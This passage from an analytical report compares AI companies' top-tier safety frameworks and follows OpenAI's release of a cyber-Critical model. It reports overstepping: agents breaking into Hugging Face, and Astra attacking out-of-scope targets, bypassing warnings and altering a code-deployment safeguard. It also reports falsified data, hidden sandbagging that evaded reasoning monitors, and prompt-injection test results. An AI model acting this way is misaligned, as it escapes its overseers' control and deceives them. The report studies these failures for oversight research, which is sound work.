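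The wording is just as loose in the lower tiers. OpenAI uses "sufficiently minimize" for both High and Critical, and the main difference is that the requirement applies earlier for Critical models. Google DeepMind uses "acceptable level" for both Tracked Capability Levels and Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" at every threshold.

Even the detailed ASL-3 standard had no pass mark. Simulated attacks had to show that real attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get substantial help, but Anthropic didn't set the required hours of testing or score. It argued that a sensible pass mark depends on other defenses, such as how fast the company can respond to a jailbreak. This is reasonable, because a jailbreak that staff fix within an hour is less dangerous than a rarer one that nobody notices for a month. Still, Anthropic could have specified a few combinations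 of test results and other defenses that would pass.

The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is harder to apply to Critical models, though. OpenAI can at least compare its safeguards for a High model with the examples in its framework's appendix, but there are no examples for Critical.

### The five parts compared

The table shows the five parts of a tier for biological and chemical weapons, the only area of misuse where all three companies have both a higher and a lower tier.

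| Tier | Threshold | Test | Safeguards | Standard of sufficiency | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Fairly specific, with a 2021 baseline | Automated tests with preset scores, then deeper studies if needed | Required security practices and examples of misuse safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" | No release until leadership accepts the safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fairly specific, but no baseline | Same process | Blank | "Sufficiently minimize", during development too | Halt development until a standard exists |
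| Google DeepMind, Tracked Capability Level | Loose | Early warning tests | Procedure for choosing them, with no security level | "Acceptable level" | No release until an internal body approves |
| Google DeepMind, CCL | Loose | Early warning tests, plus alerts set below the threshold | Same procedure, plus recommended security level 2+ | "Acceptable level", supported by a safety case | No release until an internal body approves |
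| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Fairly specific | Not fixed in advance | ASL-3 protections or better | "Strong argument" (recommended) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Most specific | Not fixed in advance | At least ASL-3 for more uses; roughly RAND level 4 recommended | "Strong argument" covering stronger attackers (recommended) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide |

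The highest tiers are vaguer than the lower ones only in some parts. OpenAI's are much vaguer about safeguards, and Anthropic's are somewhat vaguer because Anthropic recommends more at the top than it promises to do. Google DeepMind's weapons tiers give more detail about safeguards at the top. The tests and the standards for what counts as sufficient are about as loose in the higher tiers as in the lower ones, but OpenAI's decision rule is stricter for Critical than for High.

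The safeguards for automated AI research follow a similar pattern. OpenAI again lists security practices for High and prescribes a halt for Critical. Google DeepMind recommends its highest level of security for its most dangerous CCL, and Anthropic's recommendations are longer and more detailed at the corresponding threshold than at any other. But neither company commits to meeting its recommendations unilaterally.

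## What happened when a model first reached a top tier?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first told the public that the model might be Critical for cyberattack. Its framework specified no safeguards for a Critical model and required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified some. The company stopped part of its work and continued the rest under tighter controls while it decided what safeguards this model would need.

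### From August 7 to September 3

The changes began with a different model. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that use tools and act on their own) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had never placed that model in its top tier, so the extra requirements for Critical models did nothing to prevent the break-in.

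After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and strengthened the systems it trains and tests models on.

OpenAI gave the first public notice of Astra's abilities on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and experts' assessments, the company had concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical tier. This was weaker than a finding that Astra had reached it, but OpenAI still introduced stricter security controls, paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

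On August 18, OpenAI gave more detail, saying that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while it tested its safeguards with smaller-scale training and evaluations. A "significant number" of other Astra workloads would stay paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments, starting with safety research. OpenAI also said it would extend its approach beyond the current Preparedness Framework.

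That same week, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the group behind the framework. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released Astra on September 3. The larger runs that OpenAI had held back longest were for future versions of Astra.

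### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI started with public benchmarks. One of them, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports that Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

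OpenAI itself doubts that score because Astra may have learned about some of these flaws in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was given, then succeeded by using a different known flaw it recalled. Such recall would help an attacker, but the test wasn't meant to measure it.

The company therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and wrote much less text in the process. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which OpenAI is disclosing to the software's maintainers. Those two discoveries are more relevant to the Critical tier than the scores are, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and both benchmarks start from known ones.

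Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI also commissioned tests from an outside company, Irregular.

This is good evidence that Astra can break into well-defended software that people use. It is less clear whether it shows that Astra can do so in "many" critical systems, as the threshold requires. The examples in OpenAI's announcement come from one browser, its JavaScript engine and one operating system. Software like this can run on a huge number of machines, so one flaw may expose many systems, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it counts machines or kinds of software. It also didn't say which of the two routes Astra took to Critical, or how much the experts helped during their tests.

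In borderline cases like this, a company has to use its judgment, and OpenAI chose the stricter tier. That counts against the suspicion that it would read its thresholds narrowly to avoid the halt clause. But by the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it had its safeguards in place and was two days from release, so the confirmation added little burden compared with the "cannot rule out" finding of August 7.

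OpenAI had a more definite procedure for biological weapons. It gave Astra four tests of skills that might help in designing new biological agents, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects what the protein does. Each test had a provisional pass mark, and OpenAI set three of the four marks after surveying 14 outside experts. Astra missed every mark, narrowly on one test (0.53 against 0.60) and by a wide margin on another (0.45 against 0.75). OpenAI kept Astra at High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for self-improving AI.

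OpenAI reported no comparable pass mark for ExploitBench or for the newer set of flaws. A pass mark would have made the cyber decision easier to check, but it might have led to a worse decision, because Astra would have passed any mark on ExploitBench, partly from memory.

### The safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra to attack critical systems, and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High for cyberattack. The last two rows come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before release.

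| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests for harmful cyber help that are designed to trick it | 91.5% | 59% |
| Attacks systems outside its assigned task | 0% | 56% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access barrier at work | 19% | 64% |
| Follows instructions about how to word its own reasoning | 93% | 48% |
| Length of math problem it can solve without written reasoning | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

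The first three rows are improvements, and the last two are a problem for anyone trying to monitor the model.

#### Misuse

A refusal rate of 91.5 percent means about one in twelve of these requests got past the model's own refusals. The comparison with Sol may also overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI says it had attacker models write the fixed set of jailbreak prompts, instructing them to get past GPT models, and that it expected earlier models to do badly on them. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one style of attack.

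Refusals are the first layer of protection, and classifiers are another. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a program called Daybreak Blue. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including attempts to fix flaws.

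These layers could plausibly stop most misuse, but OpenAI's goal was to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra against critical systems. OpenAI didn't specify in the September 1 announcement what refusal rate it needed, or how often the layers could fail together before it would delay the release.

#### Actions nobody asked for

The Hugging Face incident led to the test in the second row of the table. OpenAI took the hardest problems from the evaluation that its agents had been working on and placed tempting targets nearby, outside the assigned task. A model that couldn't solve its problem honestly could attack one of these targets instead. Sol, running without its production safeguards, attacked one in 56 percent of tests. Astra never tried to, though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3 percent of the time.

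OpenAI says it did not train Astra on this test or on exercises built to imitate it, so the result is some evidence that Astra learned a general habit of staying within its task. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress the limits of that evidence. The test involved two planted services and one unusual kind of task, and a model that leaves those services alone might still go beyond its task elsewhere.

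Astra did overstep in other tests. It tried to get around warnings in 19 percent of one set of workplace tasks, though most of these had low stakes. OpenAI also had Astra and Sol redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case, Astra changed a safeguard that kept unreviewed code out of a live product because the safeguard blocked the user's request.

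Rates this low are reassuring for ordinary software work but harder to interpret for a model in the top cyber tier, where a single mistake could do far more damage than a badly placed piece of code.

#### Monitoring

OpenAI's second defense against the model's own actions is to monitor it and step in. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. When a detector picks up something worrying, it passes the case to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning, its actions and the history of the task. The most serious alerts page staff from the safety, security and research teams. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

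The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, but much less to OpenAI's total computing. OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review a flagged action before the task continues. When software calls the model directly, a flagged action stops the task.

Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the company already had the technology it needed but wasn't using it on all its internal work. In that case, a rule about where monitoring must run would have been more useful than a better monitor.

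Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. Much of the monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Astra writes less of this text and includes less evidence of misbehavior in it. It can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning, as the last row of the table shows, and has more control over what it does write.

To see what this could mean, OpenAI told both models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly every case for Sol but fewer than 11 percent for Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

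That finding also affects the tiers, because a company placing a model in a tier has to assume that the model is doing its best on the tests. Hiding abilities could not have lowered Astra's cyber rating, which is already at the top. Its ratings for biological weapons and self-improving AI are less certain because they depend on low scores. OpenAI's results show that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but they don't show that it did so in those tests.

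Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better. In simulations where Astra tried to sabotage OpenAI's own systems, a specialized monitor with a full view caught almost every attempt. The production monitoring system was less reliable and sometimes rated an attempt too low in priority to page the security team.

OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's good behavior and treats monitoring as an extra layer. It promises not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It gave no figure for that limit and planned to explain its approach in the following months. OpenAI's account of its safeguards for its first Critical model therefore added another standard that outsiders can't apply.

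### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, so Astra couldn't do real harm. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, about 12 percent. When the instructions ruled the internet out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

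OpenAI's own test had found no such attacks, so the result depends heavily on how a tester builds the scenario. The difference between 60 and 2 also suggests that clear instructions help a lot, but users often forget to mention things. Nor was Astra simply unaware of the limits, since it considered whether its actions were within scope in every one of a set of runs where it was more likely to overstep. It often asked the user for permission, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

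The institute couldn't tell how seriously to take these attacks, because Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation. A model that attacks only fake targets is much less dangerous than one that attacks real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they overstepped. The institute was running more experiments on this question. In separate tests, it found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research on its own initiative.

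Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly finished version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But about half of all samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting included a remark that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

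Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or documents could hijack Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5 percent chance of success against Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27 percent against Sol.

Astra got the highest score yet on a virology test run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, but it did no better than Sol on a test about human pathogens and worse on another. It was also the first model in SecureBio's tests to design workable proteins within the limits on time and computing. Designing proteins is closer to the skills in OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology than answering laboratory questions is, though it isn't the same as designing a weapon.

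These testers gave OpenAI evidence it couldn't easily have produced alone, and some of it was unflattering. But they had little time, and the UK institute didn't manage to test whether Astra evades monitors when working as an agent. The institute also took no position on whether OpenAI could monitor the model well enough. OpenAI itself decided whether its safeguards were sufficient, and its September 1 announcement doesn't include a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

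### Did OpenAI follow the halt clause?

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, kept the largest run on hold for longer, and stopped the work that failed to meet its new controls. Other training and testing continued, and development of Astra never stopped entirely.

Only part of that was a response to the Critical tier. In August, OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. In September, it linked the two-week pause specifically to the incident. The clearest response to the tier was the August 7 decision to pause Astra work that didn't meet the stricter controls, and it stopped only part of the project.

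OpenAI can still argue that it complied. The clause applies to Critical models, and until September 1 the company had found only that Astra might be one. By the time it confirmed the rating, it had already chosen the safeguards, so it had no reason to halt. Even if the clause applied from August 7, OpenAI announced its new security controls that day and stopped the work that fell short of them. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to publish a formal standard.

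On a stricter reading, OpenAI broke the clause. The clause required it to halt further development, with no exception for smaller runs or for work that met interim controls. OpenAI also attributed the change from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" to further evidence and evaluations. If Astra already had these abilities in early August, it was dangerous before OpenAI labeled it Critical, and waiting for confirmation would let a company keep developing a Critical model for as long as its tests took.

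The dates support the stricter reading in another way. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for its research and said other safeguards were still in progress. It continued to train and test models while it worked out what safeguards a model like Astra would need. A halt clause should prevent that, unless the controls announced on August 7 already amounted to a Critical standard.

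It is hard to show that they did. The August 7 list included isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption and monitoring, but OpenAI didn't say which attackers these controls should stop or how well each one had to work. The two goals it set on September 1 were closer to a standard, because OpenAI worded them for any model with Astra's level of cyber ability. But OpenAI didn't say how to tell whether a model's safeguards met them. It then judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

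The stricter reading is closer to the word "halt", but OpenAI's reading better fits the purpose of the clause if the new controls were strong enough to make continued work safe, which outsiders can't determine. OpenAI has a stronger case for how it handled the release than for continuing development, because it delayed the launch while it strengthened and tested its protections. It also reported serious weaknesses in its monitoring, but only on the day it released the model.

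The training run that OpenAI restarted on August 28 is the hardest part to defend. It was for future versions of Astra, which will probably be at least as capable. OpenAI says it first set higher requirements for the safety and security of the training environment. These may have been enough, but OpenAI restarted the run without first publishing what a Critical model needs during development.

### The framework since Astra

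In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks from AI. By mid-August, according to Constantin, the company had concluded that the framework no longer fit the systems it was building.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement for version 2, so the Critical tier still has no list of safeguards. OpenAI's lessons from Astra are spread across announcements, a system card and later guidelines. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's protections by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defenses against both misuse and misalignment after release.

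The guidelines on safety cases that OpenAI published in late September suggest a larger change. They cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behavior. But if OpenAI adopts its proposal to require safety documentation during training, it will have to justify continuing each frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not it has decided that the model is Critical.

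## Do the top tiers become clearer as models approach them?

OpenAI described the safeguards that a Critical cyber model needs on the same day it confirmed that it had such a model. Companies usually explain this kind of delay by saying that nobody can specify good safeguards for a model that is still several generations away. If that is the main reason, we should expect them to add detail to each tier as their models approach it. They did this fairly well for the lower tiers but mostly not for the highest ones, where in several cases they removed detail that earlier versions of their frameworks had contained.

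### The case for waiting

Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, which scientists can study to work out how to contain them, but a high AI Safety Level covers a system that nobody has built. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic compared defining the levels to "building the airplane while flying it" and said that rules written then for every future level would almost certainly not last.

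In February 2026, Anthropic pointed out that language models had essentially been chat interfaces in 2023. By 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A company that wrote its top-tier safeguards in 2023 might have planned for a chatbot that gives dangerous answers but overlooked an agent that breaks into another company's systems. Google DeepMind gives a similar reason for waiting to choose some of its safeguards.

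Some early details turned out to be wrong. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could pass half of a set of tasks meant to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. The five sample tasks included writing a simple worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, and adding an administrator's page to Flask, a common tool for building websites. The Flask task is now routine work for a coding model. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that these abilities didn't call for ASL-3 and that passing the tasks should only prompt more testing. If it had kept the rule, it would have had to apply costly protections against a danger it no longer believed existed.

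So the argument from uncertainty is plausible. If it is right, a company should describe a tier in more detail as its models approach it, and the lower tiers should have been just as blank when they were just as far away. If a company leaves a tier blank for some other reason, such as cost, the tier could stay blank however close its models come.

### ASL-3 in 2023 and 2024

When Anthropic first described ASL-3, its best model was Claude 2, which needed only ASL-2. The company thought ASL-3 might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it activated the ASL-3 protections 20 months later, in May 2025.

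The 2023 description was already specific. World-class experts would spend at least "many dozens of hours" per topic trying to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic would keep records of the model's inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. It would fix a newly discovered jailbreak promptly, for example within half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it.

In October 2024, seven months before activating ASL-3, Anthropic replaced the tier's specific safeguard requirements with overall standards, so that it could adapt as it learned more about the risks. The requirements became less prescriptive as models approached the tier, which seems to be the opposite of what would happen if uncertainty caused the vagueness.

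But the company also published a separate and much more detailed account of what it was building. On its policy's updates page, Anthropic described four layers of protection against misuse:

- limits on who gets which kind of access;
- classifiers that check requests and answers as they happen;
- slower monitoring that looks for threats in more depth;
- a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks afterward.

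Anthropic also listed 17 security measures, including fake model weights to trap intruders and searches of its offices for surveillance devices. It evidently knew more about ASL-3 as its models approached that level, as the argument from uncertainty predicts. But it called these descriptions "non-binding", so it was free to change the more detailed plans.

Anthropic had some reason to want that freedom, because in its first year under the policy it had broken or arguably broken several of its own specific rules. It finished one round of evaluations three days late. It replaced some of the sample tasks with tests it considered better, although the policy arguably required an update first. It had also promised that its tests would give early warning, with a sixfold margin of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) before a model became dangerous. In one area,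 it hadn't designed the tests to establish that margin, and its forecasting methods weren't good enough to establish it with confidence.

Anthropic judged that none of this created more than minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. The company had found that a three-month deadline pushed its teams to test often instead of testing well. But it could report these failures only because the rules were precise enough to show when it had broken them. It would be much harder to tell whether a company had fallen slightly short of an "overall standard".

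### The promise to define the next level

Anthropic originally responded to uncertainty by planning to define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on. Its list of commitments stated this more narrowly, in terms of evaluations: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models." Likewise, it would define ASL-5 evaluations before training ASL-4 models.

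This is a good answer because it doesn't require anyone to describe a distant model. The policy also said that if a model came close to a level Anthropic hadn't defined, training would stop until the company had defined the level and put its security measures in place. OpenAI's halt clause for Critical models is similar, but Anthropic's pause was a backup to its promise to write the definition early.

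Anthropic also sketched ASL-4 but warned that the final version would probably look very different. Under this sketch, stealing the model should be "prohibitively costly" even for a state that had help from many employees and from the model itself. Automated systems should check every use of the model, and an alarm should trigger a shutdown. Outside auditors should verify the protections. Anthropic expected the security work to need new research and several years of planning.

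In October 2024, Anthropic was still working on the thresholds that would call for ASL-4. It added a weapons threshold on March 31, 2025. A model would reach this threshold if it could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources, for example by designing new weapons. Anthropic left the safeguards to be defined in a later update.

In the same update, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

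Anthropic could have kept the promise separately for each danger, even though a model that is very good at biology and mediocre at AI research has no single "next level" overall. The March 2025 policy already had two numbered thresholds for weapons and two for AI research. For each danger, Anthropic could have promised to define the tests for the upper threshold before any model reached the lower one.

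The new deadline was also much later. Anthropic would describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. The company had originally promised to work on ASL-4 while its models were still approaching ASL-3, but now it could wait until a model was about to need ASL-4. It made this change less than two months before it activated ASL-3, when the original promise would have mattered most. Keeping the broader version of that promise would have filled in the ASL-4 safeguards, but the narrow version covered only evaluations.

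In March 2025, ASL-4 was two levels above the protections in use, whereas ASL-3 had been only one level above those in use in September 2023. But ASL-4 may have been about as far away in time as ASL-3 had been. Anthropic activated ASL-3 about 20 months after first describing it. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors in November 2026, about 20 months after the March 2025 policy, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

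The comparison is inexact because Anthropic rewrote the research threshold in the meantime and couldn't have known in 2025 how fast its models would improve. For that threshold, it also required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights, and it expected to need an argument that the model's own goals were safe. But this was far less than it had written about ASL-3 at a similar distance from reaching it.

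### Giving up ASL-4 and ASL-5

In February 2026 Anthropic stopped using numbered levels for future models. Its announcement repeated that safeguards for distant models are hard to specify, but gave other reasons for the change. Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the protections it had in mind for the higher levels might be "outright impossible" for a company to put in place alone.

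The last reason differs from uncertainty, because Anthropic needed some idea of what the higher levels would require to judge that they would be too hard to meet. It had found ASL-3 achievable at a reasonable cost, but didn't expect the same of the higher levels. The company considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but rejected this because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

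That was more honest than writing a weak ASL-4. It also led to Anthropic's more detailed recommendations for the whole industry, so in that sense the top tier became clearer as models approached it. But these recommendations don't bind Anthropic, and neither did its plans for ASL-3.

### OpenAI wrote out High and left Critical blank

OpenAI's history fits the argument from uncertainty better, at least for High, the lower of its top two tiers. The December 2023 beta of its framework had four tiers (Low, Medium, High and Critical), and OpenAI called the thresholds from Medium upward "speculative". High was nearly as vague as Critical, since OpenAI offered only general examples of safeguards for all of the tiers, such as restricting access, training the model to refuse, and removing dangerous material from the training data.

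In the April 2025 version of its risk framework, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and it added an appendix of safeguards for High models. OpenAI says it first treated a model as High for cyberattack in February 2026. It had therefore added the safeguards about ten months before it needed them for that danger.

Over the same period, OpenAI removed detail about what a Critical model would need. In 2023 it promised not to develop such a model further until safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to High. It planned to run the same evaluations with and without the safeguards, so a Critical model with its safeguards on would have had to look no more dangerous than a High one. Engineers could have worked toward this rough target, though it would have been flawed, because testers can miss a jailbreak and a thief who steals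 the weights can remove many of the safeguards.

The beta also required "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. It said the limit on development shouldn't stop work that made the model safer. The halt clause that replaced these rules in 2025 omits both points.

In 2023, OpenAI worked through a hypothetical case in which its staff forecast that a model will become Critical for cyberattack within six months. In that case, the company stops training the model until safeguards are ready, and asks for an outside audit before continuing to the point where the model would become Critical. With Astra, OpenAI first announced that the model might be Critical after testing it, less than a month before release.

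The Critical thresholds changed too, with mixed results. In 2023, a model counted as Critical for cyberattack only if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". Nobody could have tested that, and a model could have been extremely dangerous without being able to do it. The 2025 wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", sets a lower and more sensible bar but doesn't define "many". OpenAI's current description of the danger still includes the phrase "for all software", which is left over from the 2023 beta.

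For biological weapons, the 2023 version rated a model High if it could help an expert create a new threat, even a weak one. OpenAI called this a leading indicator of catastrophic new threats. In 2025 it removed this criterion, so its thresholds no longer include that step toward Critical. This may matter little in practice, since a model that can help an expert invent a pathogen can probably also help a novice make a known one. OpenAI also dropped its persuasion category, whose Critical tier covered models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

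### Google DeepMind merged and removed levels

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, had separate thresholds for models that help an amateur make a known biological threat and models that help an expert make a new one. The company dropped the expert threshold in February 2025, and its framework still has no equivalent. Under the February 2025 version, a model reached one of the two cyber thresholds if it cut the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. By September 2025, Google DeepMind had merged the two cyber thresholds and replaced the factor of ten with "additional expected harm at severe scale".

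It became clearer about security over the same period. In 2024 it described several levels of protection but hadn't decided which CCL needed which, and in 2025 it made those recommendations. For misuse, it originally included a top level of protection that would prevent all access to a dangerous ability, but acknowledged that how to achieve this was an open research problem. It later replaced its misuse levels with its current procedure for choosing safeguards and writing a safety case.

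In February 2025 Google DeepMind also added two levels for models that might deceive their developers. For the lower one, it suggested using an automated monitor to read the model's written reasoning. The upper one covered models that could get around such a monitor, and for those the company said only that it was researching what to do. Uncertainty explains this gap well, because nobody had a proven method. But in April 2026 Google DeepMind merged misalignment with automated research instead of filling in the gap as a separate tier.

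### Fixed goals and flexible methods

Anthropic has a point when it objects to rigid lists of controls. The Flask task shows how quickly a specific test can become outdated, and specific safeguards can become outdated just as quickly. A company that promised in 2023 to use a particular classifier might now have to keep running it alongside a better one just to honor its policy.

However, a company can commit to a goal without committing to a method. Anthropic did this for ASL-3 when it named the kinds of attackers that its security should stop and left its engineers to decide how. (It narrowed that list of attackers in May 2025, the month ASL-3 took effect.)

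Anthropic's goals for the top tier have lasted better than it expected. The 2023 sketch of ASL-4 called for security against states and insiders, close monitoring, outside checks, and an "affirmative case" that the model wouldn't undermine its developers. The 2026 recommendations and plans for automated research cover nearly the same ground, even though models changed enormously in those years.

OpenAI's two goals for Astra, preventing misuse and containing the model's own harmful actions, didn't depend on new discoveries either. The High tier already covered both dangers in April 2025, so OpenAI could have written stricter versions of these goals for the Critical tier then. It would still have had to wait to learn which monitors worked best on Astra.

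A company also has to choose the right kind of goal. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, criticizes Anthropic's early ASL-4 misuse threshold for comparing the risk from AI with the risk from all other sources, which is uncertain and can change. If terrorists became better at making weapons without AI, for example, a model could add more danger than before and still stay under the limit. IAPS would prefer an absolute limit on risk, which wouldn't go out of date when attackers or safeguards changed. However, a company would need a credible way to estimate whether its model was below that limit.

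### How much uncertainty explains

The table compares when companies described a tier's safeguards with when they first needed them.

| Tier | Safeguards described | First needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | September 2023, in detail | May 2025 |
| OpenAI, High for cyberattack | April 2025, in detail | February 2026 |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | February 2026, mostly as recommendations | November 2026 |
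| OpenAI, Critical for cyberattack | September 2026, as two goals | August or September 2026 |

Uncertainty is a good explanation for missing methods and test scores. Companies had to see how people attacked real models before they could design good classifiers, and work with agents before they knew how to monitor them. Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for missing goals, because Anthropic wrote reasonable ones in 2023. And it doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level just as it was coming due, or why OpenAI removed its rough standard for Critical models without replacing it.

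Biological weapons will be a useful test of whether the top tiers become clearer as models approach them. OpenAI has no safeguards for a Critical model in that category, but Astra came close to one of the four provisional pass marks. If OpenAI has left the safeguards out because of uncertainty, it should be able to describe them before a model reaches that tier.

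## Can evaluations show that a model has reached a top tier?

Once a company has built a model, it can test it, which removes much of the uncertainty about whether the model has reached some top thresholds. For example, OpenAI could support Astra's cyber rating by having the model find unknown software flaws. Other thresholds are harder to test. Nobody can safely have a model help make and release a new pathogen, and some thresholds concern harmful actions that a model might take only once in many thousands of tasks.

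A model's success on a test is also stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a hardened system clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind adds that outsiders may try much harder than the company did. The problem is worse for the top weapons thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic, because these concern well-funded experts, who could probably get more out of a model than most testers can.

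### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic says that in biology its models have entered a "zone of ambiguity", where its quick tests can't show whether the risk is low or high.

Quick tests mostly measure what people or models can do on a computer, where AI makes a large difference. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models got about 17 percent of biology problems right, compared with 5 percent for novices with only the internet. On a virology test, the scores were 28 and 5 percent. Someone making a weapon also has to keep cells alive, handle equipment and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, and a written test can't show whether a model helps with these tasks.

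Anthropic didn't name the laboratory trial it supported to get better evidence, but it was most likely the one that *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). One of that trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic helped to found.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use routinely. Nobody taught the participants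 the methods or told them which materials to choose. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
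| Prediction by biology experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

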